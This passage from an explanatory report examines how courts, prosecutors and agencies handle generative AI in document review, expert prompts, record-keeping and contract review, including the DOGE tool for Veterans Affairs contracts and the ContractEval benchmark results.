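None of the three demands challenged LinkedIn's plan to use the model's output as the final decision on responsiveness. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) and Reema Holz, a colleague at the law firm DLA Piper, call Schulte the first federal decision to accept that use of generative AI, but acknowledge that the plaintiffs did not challenge it and the court did not question it. Beeler therefore let the practice stand without having to decide whether it was reasonable, and a future plaintiff who objects to it could fairly say that she never ruled on the point. Her order also does not bind any other court.

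Software had kept unread documents out of productions before, as in Da Silva Moore. Schulte was new because the software worked only from written instructions, without training on lawyers' decisions in the case.

### A sample of 300 documents from Uber

Two days after Beeler signed her order, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the same district took a different approach to a similar complaint. In Federal Trade Commission v. Uber Technologies, described in eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Uber's reviewers were training a traditional TAR system and had marked only about 10% of documents as responsive. Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected the reviewers were too strict. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," Hixson wrote. He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300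 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked as non-responsive in the first training set. If the sample showed that the reviewers were training the system badly, the court could order Uber to retrain it. Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% because the production deadline was only 11 days away.

The FTC's evidence was not obviously better than that of the plaintiffs in Schulte. From Uber's first production, the FTC had calculated that the total would be about 72,000 documents, which it called "shockingly low", while Uber expected about 156,000. Hixson ordered a small, cheap test without first requiring proof of a deficiency. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the older TAR decisions are split on how much a producing party must reveal, and expect that courts may continue to differ where no protocol settles the matter.

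Hixson's remedy would need some adaptation for LinkedIn, because aiR had no training set to sample. The plaintiffs could ask for a sample of the documents that aiR rejected, or for its instructions on what to look for. The instructions would show directly how LinkedIn's lawyers read the requests, but they may count as work product, which is material that lawyers prepare for litigation and opponents normally cannot demand. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), another case in the district, the court held that prompts written by lawyers can have this protection, as Inside Class Actions' *The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) reports. Those lawyers were using prompts to investigate a claim, and Berman and colleagues regard it as an open question whether courts will protect instructions for a document review in the same way.

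### What the Cerebras parties agreed

The plaintiffs in James v. Cerebras Systems are authors who allege that Cerebras, a company best known for its AI chips, trained its Cerebras-GPT language models on pirated books. The two sides negotiated a discovery protocol, which Illman signed in early July 2026. It has separate rules for search terms, TAR and "AI responsiveness review". In the podcast episode *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, the lawyer Kelly Twigger describes it as the first agreed protocol she has seen that treats generative AI review as a separate category. The terms below come from her account and from eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026).

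| Subject | What a party using AI review must do |
|---|---|
| System | Name each model, its version and where it runs, and state that the e-discovery industry generally accepts the system as reasonably reliable |
| Documents | Explain how it chose the documents, including any earlier filtering, and how it reviewed the types it kept from the AI |
| Instructions | Disclose all prompts, templates and settings, and send marked-up changes to prompts within three business days |
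| Proprietary prompts | List any that it withholds and let the opposing lawyers alone inspect them |
| Scores | Explain the scoring and thresholds, and report how many documents fell into each category |
| People | Identify those who designed, trained and validated the system, with their qualifications, and those who oversaw the review |
| Quality control | Have people confirm privilege decisions, and check for hallucination, oversummarization and misclassification |
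| Validation | Sample the excluded documents at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and report richness, recall, precision and elusion |
| Excess elusion | Confer with the other side and take corrective measures if elusion exceeds 3% |
| Combined methods | Disclose any plan to use two filters on the same documents, compare the results with and without the combination, and let the other side sample what the filters removed |
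| Security and records | Keep processing inside the secure review system, and retain prompt logs and configuration records |

The term on combined methods covers the process that the Schulte plaintiffs objected to, keyword filtering followed by AI review. It gives the other side a way to measure the loss of relevant documents, but does not forbid the combination.

Twigger says that she would never have agreed to these terms, since neither Rule 26 nor Rule 34 requires a party to disclose its prompts or its elusion rate. Her best guess is that Cerebras agreed because its lawyers also defend OpenAI in similar copyright cases, where OpenAI lost most of its disclosure disputes, so they may have found it cheaper to settle the terms in advance.

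Minerva26, Twigger's company, overstates the contrast between the two judges' orders when it sees "opposite instincts" in them. Illman approved terms that nobody disputed, while Beeler had to apply a protocol that required little more than notice. But Minerva26 is right that a party wanting to see error rates should get the requirement into the protocol before discovery begins, and WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* gives the same advice.

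A party can also ask the court for such a term if its opponent refuses. In Andersen v. Stability AI (2025), again in the Northern District of California, the defendants' draft protocol for electronically stored information (ESI) did not mention validation. The court found it "appropriate for the ESI protocol to meaningfully address validation procedures", as quoted in EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025). The plaintiffs did not have to find a gap in a production first.

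### How much a 3% limit on elusion guarantees

For a large collection, the usual formula puts the sample that the Cerebras protocol requires at 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or 2,401 documents. A margin of five points instead of two would require only 385. The check that Peck approved in 2012 used 2,399 documents, although Twigger considers the Cerebras requirement very demanding by the standards of earlier TAR cases. At the pace of the Redgrave reviewers, reading the sample would take about 60 to 80 hours. That is a modest cost in a class action against a technology company, but could be prohibitive in a small dispute.

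The sample would measure elusion quite precisely. The two-point margin is the worst case, which applies when about half of the sampled documents are responsive. If elusion is around 3%, the margin is about 0.7 points.

The 3% limit is less strict than it sounds. The human-led review in the Redgrave experiment would have met it, even though it missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

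The duty to report recall is therefore more valuable than the limit on elusion. An opponent who received the Redgrave figures under the Cerebras terms would see the 64% recall as well as the reassuring 3% elusion, and could object. But Twigger describes a threshold only for elusion, so the opponent would have to persuade the other side or the judge that 64% was too low. Twigger says that lawyers have generally treated recall of 70 to 80% as defensible.

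### Gormsen v. Meta

A British tribunal had considered aiR six months before Schulte. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025) is a ruling on disclosure, the British term for discovery, in a claim for roughly £3 billion on behalf of about 46.6 million Facebook users. As in Schulte, the side requesting documents wanted the tool used more. Meta had argued that Gormsen's requests were disproportionate, and she answered that AI could cut the cost of meeting them.

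Her expert described a process in which aiR scores each document. People then read every document that aiR rates relevant or very relevant, every document that produces an error and some of the borderline ones. Documents rated not relevant get only a limited quality check. Meta preferred Relativity's older Active Learning tool. Meta's expert said aiR could handle only about 250,000 documents per run, and one of its witnesses called a review led by generative AI "experimental".

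The Tribunal found Meta's plan workable but declined to prescribe any tool. It left the choice to a "Designated Solicitor" at Meta's law firm, who is personally responsible for the exercise. The solicitor and a representative of Meta must each verify it in a statement of truth. The Tribunal recognized Meta's doubts about whether aiR could cope with a case of this size, but it did not regard AI as experimental when lawyers use it "to supplement and assist human review" in the way Gormsen's expert had described. That use is narrower than the one in Schulte, where people checked only samples of the documents that aiR marked as responsive. The Tribunal also accepted that cheaper review can affect how much disclosure is proportionate, but did not accept that it fully answers a complaint about cost.

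The additional human reading in Gormsen's proposal does little to catch missed documents. A person would normally confirm that documents rated relevant are relevant, which reduces overproduction. A responsive document that aiR rated not relevant would be found only if it fell within the limited check, much as at LinkedIn. Human confirmation can also lower recall, as it did in the Redgrave experiment.

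The ruling does not bind the High Court in London. Ellie Mills writes in *The Use of AI in Disclosure*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the court endorsed predictive coding in two 2016 cases, one of them over a party's objection. When she wrote, it had not yet given a similar judgment on a language model.

### Ordinary TAR or separate rules

Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that generative review should be treated as ordinary technology-assisted review. The firm argues that a language model is another predictive engine in a familiar workflow, in which lawyers define the task, prepare the software, apply it and validate the results. The statistics support this view, because a random sample of discarded documents measures misses in the same way whether a language model, an older classifier or a junior lawyer made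 them. Special rules could also push parties towards worse methods. Parties that use only human reviewers do not normally have to report their recall, so if only AI users had to publish error rates, some would choose human review to avoid the scrutiny.

The main argument for separate rules is that an opponent can inspect less of a language model's review. Traditional TAR leaves a set of training documents, which the parties can agree to exchange, as in Da Silva Moore, or a judge can order one side to sample, as in Uber. A language model working from instructions leaves no such set, and one badly worded sentence in those instructions can exclude a whole class of documents. If the instructions are also protected work product, the opponent has less to examine than it had ten years ago. Twigger adds that suppliers update their models often, so a team may test one version and finish the review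 with another. Courts and researchers also have over a decade of experience with TAR but no comparable experience with language models.

These are good reasons for rules about instructions and model versions, but weaker reasons for a special rule on error rates, which lawyers measure the same way for every kind of software. It would also be hard to say which tools such a rule covers. The Cerebras definition of AI review includes deep-learning classifiers and tools that compare documents by numerical similarity, and some products sold as TAR may well use the same techniques.

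Beeler's decision to call aiR a form of TAR probably mattered less than the short disclosure clause she had to apply. Arnold & Porter accept that a protocol's TAR requirements would likely also apply to generative review. If paragraph 5(a) had required a party using TAR to report its recall and elusion, LinkedIn would have had to report them for aiR without the plaintiffs first having to find a missing document.

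## Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon and the duty to keep records

LinkedIn could withhold its error rates because American courts rarely make a party explain how it searched its own files. An expert hired to testify, however, must normally give the other side a written report containing every opinion and the basis for it, and opposing lawyers may ask about the method. In Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises, also reported as Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil, a federal court in Connecticut applied these rules to a historian whose assistant had used a language model to choose the documents she read. The court ordered her side to disclose the prompts (the written instructions to the model), but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

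### A sieve for Shell's documents

In 2021, the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), a Boston environmental group, sued Shell and other operators of a fuel terminal in New Haven. It alleges that they failed to prepare the terminal for rising seas and stronger storms, which could wash oil and toxic chemicals into nearby waters and neighborhoods. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to testify about what Shell knew of these risks and when. ACEDS's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), a case note that first appeared on Minerva26's blog, describes her method.

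Oreskes's research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, ran the documents Shell had produced through OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, on a Microsoft cloud server that CLF says it rented for this case alone. The models returned lists of Bates numbers, the page numbers that lawyers stamp on documents they produce. Oreskes served her report in May 2025 and testified in September that she had used "AI as a sieve". She said she had read every document the models picked out and that AI had generated nothing in the report.

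CLF's account of its records changed. In August 2025 it told Shell that it had stored no experimental prompts. In December Kaurov declared that he had not kept "a complete native prompt/output log", and by June 2026 CLF maintained that no log existed in any form. In December 2025 Shell asked the court to compel production of the AI materials or, failing that, to sanction CLF for not preserving evidence, according to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*.

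### The orders of May and November 2026

Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell on 18 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first federal decision to require an expert to disclose AI prompts.

CLF argued that prompts were not discoverable at all. Farrish answered, "An expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery," as reprinted in Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery*. He counted narrowing down the documents Shell produced as part of Oreskes's method. CLF also cited an agreement between the parties that shielded experts' notes and drafts. Farrish replied that such an agreement must be "quite clear", and that a prompt was far from obviously a note. CLF's last argument was that the team had used search terms, not prompts, and had already handed them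 over. But Kaurov's own declaration used the word "prompt", so Shell's request rested on more than suspicion.

Farrish did not find that any prompts survived. He ordered CLF to revise its discovery responses under oath, and CLF could face sanctions if its answer later proved untrue.

CLF took six objections to the district judge, Vernon Oliver. The most promising was the procedural objection that Shell had asked for the prompts only in emails and letters, never in a formal request. Oliver suspended the order on 3 June while he considered the objections. Shell responded that AI deserved no "special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026). In November 2026 Oliver overruled every objection and affirmed the order. CLF has until 18 December to comply, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*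 (2026).

Oliver upheld Farrish's view that the prompts are part of the expert's method, and added an independent ground. Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to include the basis for each opinion, and Oliver held that prompts used to decide which documents the expert reads are part of that basis.

A party has to reveal details of a method when its opponent properly asks for them, but it must put the basis of an opinion in the report without being asked. Objecting to emailed requests therefore doesn't excuse leaving the basis out. Omitting it also carries a harsher penalty. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that omits required information generally can't use that information or witness at trial, unless the omission was harmless or substantially justified. Shell could therefore try to exclude Oreskes's opinions, although the two orders concern only disclosure.

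CLF still has a problem if every prompt is gone. ACEDS argues that CLF must at least ask Microsoft, whose cloud service may keep prompts and outputs for a short time to monitor abuse. Microsoft has probably deleted any copies of work from the spring and summer of 2025. If Kaurov's account was set to keep nothing, Shell can invoke Rule 37(e), which lets a court remedy the harm when a party loses electronic evidence it should have taken reasonable steps to preserve. The most severe sanctions require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and Farrish made no finding of bad faith.

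### Why a filter matters as much as a conclusion

According to the AI security company JetStream Security, CLF also argued that the prompts were used only to filter documents, not to form opinions. But the reliability of an opinion about what a company knew is limited by the documents it is based on, and Oreskes read everything the model selected without seeing the documents it excluded.

A search for documents that discuss sea-level rise might miss an engineer's memo proposing higher walls around the tanks after a hurricane. Without that memo, a historian could conclude that the company had ignored the danger. A search for evidence that Shell knew about flooding might return the warnings but leave out the precautions. The resulting report would be one-sided even though every quotation in it was genuine.

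This is also why a list of search terms is not enough. An ordinary keyword search for "sea level rise" retrieves the documents that contain those words. ACEDS points out that with GPT-4o, the phrase is only one part of an instruction to read a document, decide whether it discusses the subject and return its number. Changing "discusses" to "mentions" could change the result considerably, even though the search term stays the same.

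Prompts can also show whether an expert was looking for an answer or for support for a conclusion already chosen. In a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people, surviving ChatGPT prompts revealed how an expert for 3M had produced his report. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) takes its headline from one of those prompts.

Shell is better placed than the plaintiffs in Schulte, however, because the documents are its own. It can search them for the engineer's memo and confront Oreskes with it. If CLF kept the lists of Bates numbers, either side could also sample the rejected documents and estimate elusion without seeing the prompts. Neither method would show Shell why a document was rejected, and in particular whether the instructions favored one conclusion. Shell can question Kaurov, as it could question a student whom a historian had sent to an archive, but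 few people could recall months of prompts accurately.

### What a usable record contains

The Cerebras agreement already required the parties to keep prompt logs and configuration records. A reviewer needs somewhat more than these records to reconstruct how a model sorted a collection.

| Record | What to save | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its settings, the date and where it ran | Which system made the decision |
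| Prompts | The full wording of every version, in order, including instructions that the software adds | What the model was looking for |
| Inputs | Each document's number and digital fingerprint, and the text that the model received | Whether a conversion or length limit removed something |
| Outputs | Every label, score and reason, including rejections and errors | Which documents the model dropped |
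| Human changes | Who changed a result, when and why | Whether a person or the model made the final decision |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different code, so a matching fingerprint shows that two copies are identical.

The rejections are the easiest part to lose because a team that only wants the relevant documents has no immediate use for them. They take up little space, since the model's answers on all 204,444 of LinkedIn's documents would fill about 0.4 gigabytes at two kilobytes each.

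### Why running the prompt again may not help

A team that saved its prompt but not the results may be unable to recreate them, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and most systems then choose partly at random. If a model labels a document as relevant with probability *p*, two separate runs will disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 that is 32%, so about 320 out of 1,000 such documents would get different labels. At *p* = 0.99 it is only 2%. Disagreements are therefore concentrated among borderline documents, which are also the ones lawyers are most likely to argue about.

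Most systems have a setting that reduces this randomness to zero, but small differences can remain because computers round numbers as they calculate. A computer that rounded every step to a whole number would get 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Language models round much more finely, over billions of steps, and the order of the steps can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference is enough to change a word and everything the model writes after it.

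The model may also have changed. Providers update models under the same name and withdraw old ones, and a court may take up the question more than a year after the review, as it did here. Kaurov's work would be particularly hard to repeat because, by ACEDS's account, he used the model interactively. Each prompt may have depended on the previous answer, so one missing step could change all the later ones.

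Rerunning a saved prompt is still a useful way to test a method. If ten runs agree on nearly every document, chance probably had little effect on the original result. But only the saved outputs can prove which documents the model rejected the first time. They can't show whether those rejections were correct, so a person also has to review a sample of the rejected documents.

### What prosecutors will ask

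Companies that are not in litigation now also have a reason to keep such records. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI, which the Trump administration calls "Super Intelligence". In the memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche directs prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of the system's actions. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies.

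Blanche specifically addresses zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. He does not condemn it, but tells prosecutors to consider whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of how the company used the AI, and whether the company kept other evidence.

A company might ask a model whether a planned advertisement is lawful, get a yes and run it. If prosecutors investigate, the company may want to show that it acted carefully. The model's answer alone would be poor evidence of care, because without the prompt the company can't prove that it told the model the one fact that made the advertisement illegal.

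Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and prescribes no record-keeping procedure. It still matters in practice because prosecutors have discretion over whether to bring charges, and they consider how well a company controlled its risks when they decide. A company that keeps no records doesn't violate the memorandum, but it loses a way to defend itself.

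### Keeping a record while deleting the data

Meanwhile, courts seem to be moving in the opposite direction. A protective order limits how parties to a lawsuit may use each other's confidential documents, and several now cover AI tools. In Morgan v. V2X, an employment discrimination case in Colorado, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell changed the order in March 2026 because the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, wanted to use AI. The order now bars anyone from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider from training on the material and from sharing it with outsiders, except where the service requires sharing. Smith (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*, adds that the order also requires a right to have the data deleted.

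The protective order in Airbnb v. Tillman, a trademark case in Kansas, requires a party to certify in writing, before submitting confidential material to an AI tool, that it can delete the material, keep unauthorized people out and provide a secure environment. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself, gave OpenAI's Codex program access to a folder containing Airbnb's files without certifying anything. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his drive. On 2 December 2026 Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access counted as submission. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb its expenses for the sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had admitted he could not vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder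 access was submission*).

One system can usually satisfy both the prosecutors and these judges, because they are mostly concerned with different copies. The protective orders restrict what happens to confidential documents inside the provider's system, while prosecutors want a reliable account, which the company can keep on its own server. A company can therefore agree on zero retention with the provider and have its own software save each prompt before sending it and each answer when it returns. CLF came close to this with a private Microsoft set-up, but it lacked a log on its own side. Shell had complained that uploading its documents broke the protective order, but the parties settled that point in April 2026 after discussing the set-up.

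Such a log needs protection too, because prompts and answers often quote the documents. During the case, the company should restrict access to the log as it would to the documents. When the order requires deletion, the company can remove the quoted text and, if the order allows, keep the document numbers, fingerprints, labels, model version and general instructions. It could then still show which document the model rejected and why, but could no longer read the document. The party that produced the document would normally still have the original, and a court could match it to the log entry by its fingerprint.

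This solution is harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot account, where the provider holds the conversation history and the user has little control over backups. Even business contracts for zero retention have exceptions that vary by provider, so a lawyer has to read them before certifying that deletion is possible. An agent that sends emails or books orders also leaves records in other companies' systems, and those records may be missing from the user's log.

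A deadline for deleting documents can conflict with the duty to preserve evidence. Suppose a protective order requires a company to delete its opponent's documents within 60 days of the end of a case, and prosecutors open an investigation on day 30. If the company deletes the files, it may destroy evidence, and if it keeps them, it disobeys the court. It would have to ask the judge to change the order before the deadline. Lawyers can avoid this problem by negotiating an exception for investigations when they draft the protective order, and a clause on which parts of the AI log may be kept after the case ends.

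## The contract-review tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia built a tool that picked contracts for cancellation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He built it for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. The tool used OpenAI models to label contracts "MUNCHABLE" if the VA could supposedly do without them, and it flagged more than 2,000. Lavingia posted the script online in late March, and anyone can read its prompts. The VA itself had not disclosed that AI helped choose the contracts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In June 2025 the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of the code and the flagged contracts. The half a dozen specialists in AI and procurement it consulted all called the script flawed.

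A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA has about 76,000. Lavingia was a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write the code.

### The first 10,000 characters

For each contract, the script sent the model two requests. The first asked for basic facts, such as the supplier, the service and the total value, and the second asked whether the contract was munchable. Both included only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, which ProPublica puts at about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English the figure is nearer 1,700. According to a comment in the code, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the text was cut because of the limit on how much the model could take.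 OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

Truncating contracts this way limits recall however good the model is. If a decisive sentence is equally likely to be anywhere in a 50,000-character contract, even a perfect model given only the first 10,000 characters would miss it 80% of the time, with no warning in the output.

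Cutting each contract to its first few pages also worked against the administration's aims. Lavingia had told the model to flag contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion programs, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract were very unlikely to mention these programs. He could have kept the old model and sent each contract in several pieces, which would have required more requests and an extra step to combine the answers.

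### 1,100 contracts at $34 million each

The model assigned a value of $34 million to each of about 1,100 contracts, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Together these values come to about $37 billion. The VA committed $78 billion to contracts of every kind in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Veterans Affairs* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A total nearly half that size should have made anyone who added up the values suspicious.

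ProPublica calls these values hallucinated. It traces some of the tool's wrong values to outdated versions of a contract and others to an irrelevant number on the page. The second cause would explain why the same figure recurred. The number may be the small-business size standard, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. That standard is a limit on a supplier's revenue. It appears on the first page of a common federal order form and is $34 million for several industries.

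A contract value that does not exist is an invented contract term, whatever its origin. These values were easy to check because the correct ones are in USASpending, a public database. Lavingia could have avoided the errors by taking the values from there. He said that VA staff later corrected them. Invented quotations, such as those in Deloitte's compliance report for the Australian government, take longer to check because someone has to look up each source.

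### What the prompts treated as dispensable

Lavingia told the model to spare "direct patient care". Two other lines in the prompt had the most influence on the results. One marked anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" as munchable, and the other did the same for services that the department's own employees could easily take over. The prompt listed ten kinds of task as easy to take over, including call centers and basic IT support, but the experts still considered both lines poorly defined. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices, in one case on the grounds that the service was far from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that judging which jobs staff could do requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the available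 workforce. The first pages of a contract don't contain that information. The department also had a hiring freeze at the time.

Some of the instructions conflicted. A list of exceptions exempted audits and compliance reviews, but the model was also told to cancel "soft services" such as administrative consulting. It flagged many audit and compliance contracts as soft services, in one case after describing the work as essential for accurate medical records. Lavingia also told it to cancel "healthcare technology management" but to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment. In hospitals, healthcare technology management usually means keeping medical equipment in working order, so the same contract could fit both instructions.

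The tool treated missing information as a reason to label a contract munchable. In one case the model entered "not found" in every field and still labeled the contract munchable, citing no evidence of essential care. The contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text called them "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model missed this passage, which may have come after the cutoff, or the software may have failed to extract it. The prompts allowed "not found" as an answer about facts, but offered no similar answer on whether a contract was dispensable. With such an option, the script could have sent the contract to a person.

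Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt after looking at earlier results, but every correction ProPublica found dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia guessed that someone at DOGE had complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". Such revisions would probably put more useful contracts on the list.

### Who checked the list

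Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. He said that nobody terminated a contract without human review, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and called the project a "commonsense precedent".

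Human review is better placed to catch the most harmful errors here than in discovery, where the relevant documents a model misses go unread. The most harmful error here is to flag a contract that veterans need, and people are supposed to read every flagged contract. But reviewers still need the whole contract and enough time to read it.

Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. Both concern the period before Lavingia arrived, so they don't show how staff handled his list. However, the VA's inspector general also found that some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). Two hundred reviews in an eight-hour day would leave less than two and a half minutes for each. GAO counted roughly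 3,050 contracting officials on 1 April 2025, so an equal split of the department's 76,000 contracts would have given each official about 25. By the end of November, the number of officials had fallen by 15%.

ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. One maintained a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another provided tools to measure and improve nursing care. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because officials were also choosing contracts in other ways. The VA had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started, according to a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025).

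### The inspector general's review

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote that letter a week after ProPublica's report. They asked the inspector general to examine the cancellations and the use of AI in choosing them. Their staff had analysed more than 650 terminated contracts and concluded that most appeared to provide services directly to veterans or support critical operations.

The inspector general reported in September 2026 that the department had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, worth about $1.1 billion (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). It had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775. An action can be a single order under a larger contract, so some of the 435 were only parts of contracts. Officials said the terminations had "no negative impact".

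Heckman reports that the department generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts, but this does not show that the model read the contracts correctly. These were terminations "for convenience", which the government may make when it considers them in its interest, so it can lawfully end a contract that a model has misread.

Four out of five of the reviewed actions survived, which may mean that human review removed most of the bad choices. But the totals don't show which contracts the tool had flagged, so they can't be used to calculate its error rate. The department's early figures were unreliable. According to Oliverio's *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), it first reported $120.9 billion in terminated contracts, about 110 times the final amount. However, a total can be inflated without an AI error. GAO's *DOGE Wall of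 Receipts* (2026) describes a Defense Department contract for which DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings although nobody had terminated it.

### How often models overlook a clause

Measuring missed clauses requires contracts in which experts have already marked every relevant passage. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 102 real commercial contracts that trained law students had annotated under the supervision of experienced lawyers. It tested 19 models with questions about 41 types of clause, such as governing law, caps on liability and audit rights. Each model received the whole contract, untruncated, and had to return the exact sentences that answered the question or reply "no related clause". The contract contained a relevant clause in about 30% of the more than 4,100 contract-question pairs.

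The main measure of missed clauses is how often a model replied "no related clause" when there was one. This rate must be a share of the cases in which a clause existed, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a share of "test cases". One model had a rate of 30.6%. If that were a share of all test cases, the model would have missed every clause, but its other scores show that it found some.

The first column of figures below comes from the paper. The other two are calculated from its F1 and F2 scores, which weight precision and recall differently. For example, recall equals 3 ÷ (5/F2 − 2/F1). The last column is rounded to the nearest five points.

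| Model | Said "no related clause" when one existed | Returned the full clause when one existed | Returned text when no clause existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 71% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 62% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 69% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 41% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 31% | 85% |

The first three are large commercial models, and the last three are small ones that a company can run on its own computers. The fourth commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, had a rate of 7.2%. The paper's text gives a range of 25% to 28% for Llama and a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, but its detailed results list 21.4% and 28.5%.

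These rates count only complete misses. GPT-4.1 returned no clause in 7% of the cases where one existed, but it returned incomplete or wrong text in nearly a quarter. The scoring is strict, since an answer fails if it leaves out any part of the marked passage. Sometimes the omission hardly matters, but the missing part may be an exception that changes the clause's meaning.

The table also shows why a low miss rate can be misleading. Gemma 3 4B never wrongly marked a clause as absent, which Liu and colleagues call impressive, but this was because it returned text for almost every question. Gemini's 1.1% miss rate has a similar drawback: it returned text for about half of the questions that the contract didn't answer, and a lawyer would have to read and reject all of that text.

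In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in contracts and asked models whether anything was wrong. In one extreme case, where the flaw was missing text, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 96% of the altered contracts but was only 50% accurate, because it also flagged nearly all the unaltered ones.

Law firms are interested in small models because they can run on the firm's own computers, which client documents then never leave. In ContractEval, these models generally missed more clauses. Letting Qwen3 8B reason before it answered cut its rate of missed clauses from 24.8% to 11.0%, while one compressed version, which needs only a quarter of the memory, raised it to 30.6%.

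### Results from 2026

The models in ContractEval date from around mid-2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. In 2026 the contract-software company Ivo and the AI company micro1 produced ContractBench, a newer test of contract review. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) write in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that it showed models still had substantial limitations when a review depends on context. They disclose that all three of them work for micro1 and that Yang led the development of its legal benchmarks.

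They also cite a result from outside their company. In October 2026 the testing firm Vals AI ran the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the legal software company Harvey created, and the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. A model can fail that many tasks and still do most of the work correctly. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 93% of the time, it would meet all 20 in only 0.93²⁰, or 23%, of its attempts.

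### Ten missed clauses in 500 contracts

Suppose a company has 500 contracts with one critical clause in each, and its model misses 2% of such clauses, a rate within the range of the commercial models in ContractEval. On average, the model would miss 10 clauses. If the misses are independent, the actual number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of no misses is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000. In practice, misses may come in groups, because a supplier often uses the same template for many customers, and a model that overlooks a clause in one copy will probably overlook it in the others.

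These ten misses would barely lower the average accuracy. If the company asks all 41 ContractEval questions about every contract, it gets 20,500 answers. With ten misses and no other errors, the accuracy is 99.95%. Most of the correct answers say that a clause is absent. In ContractEval, a program that replied "no related clause" to every question would be right about 70% of the time without finding any clauses.

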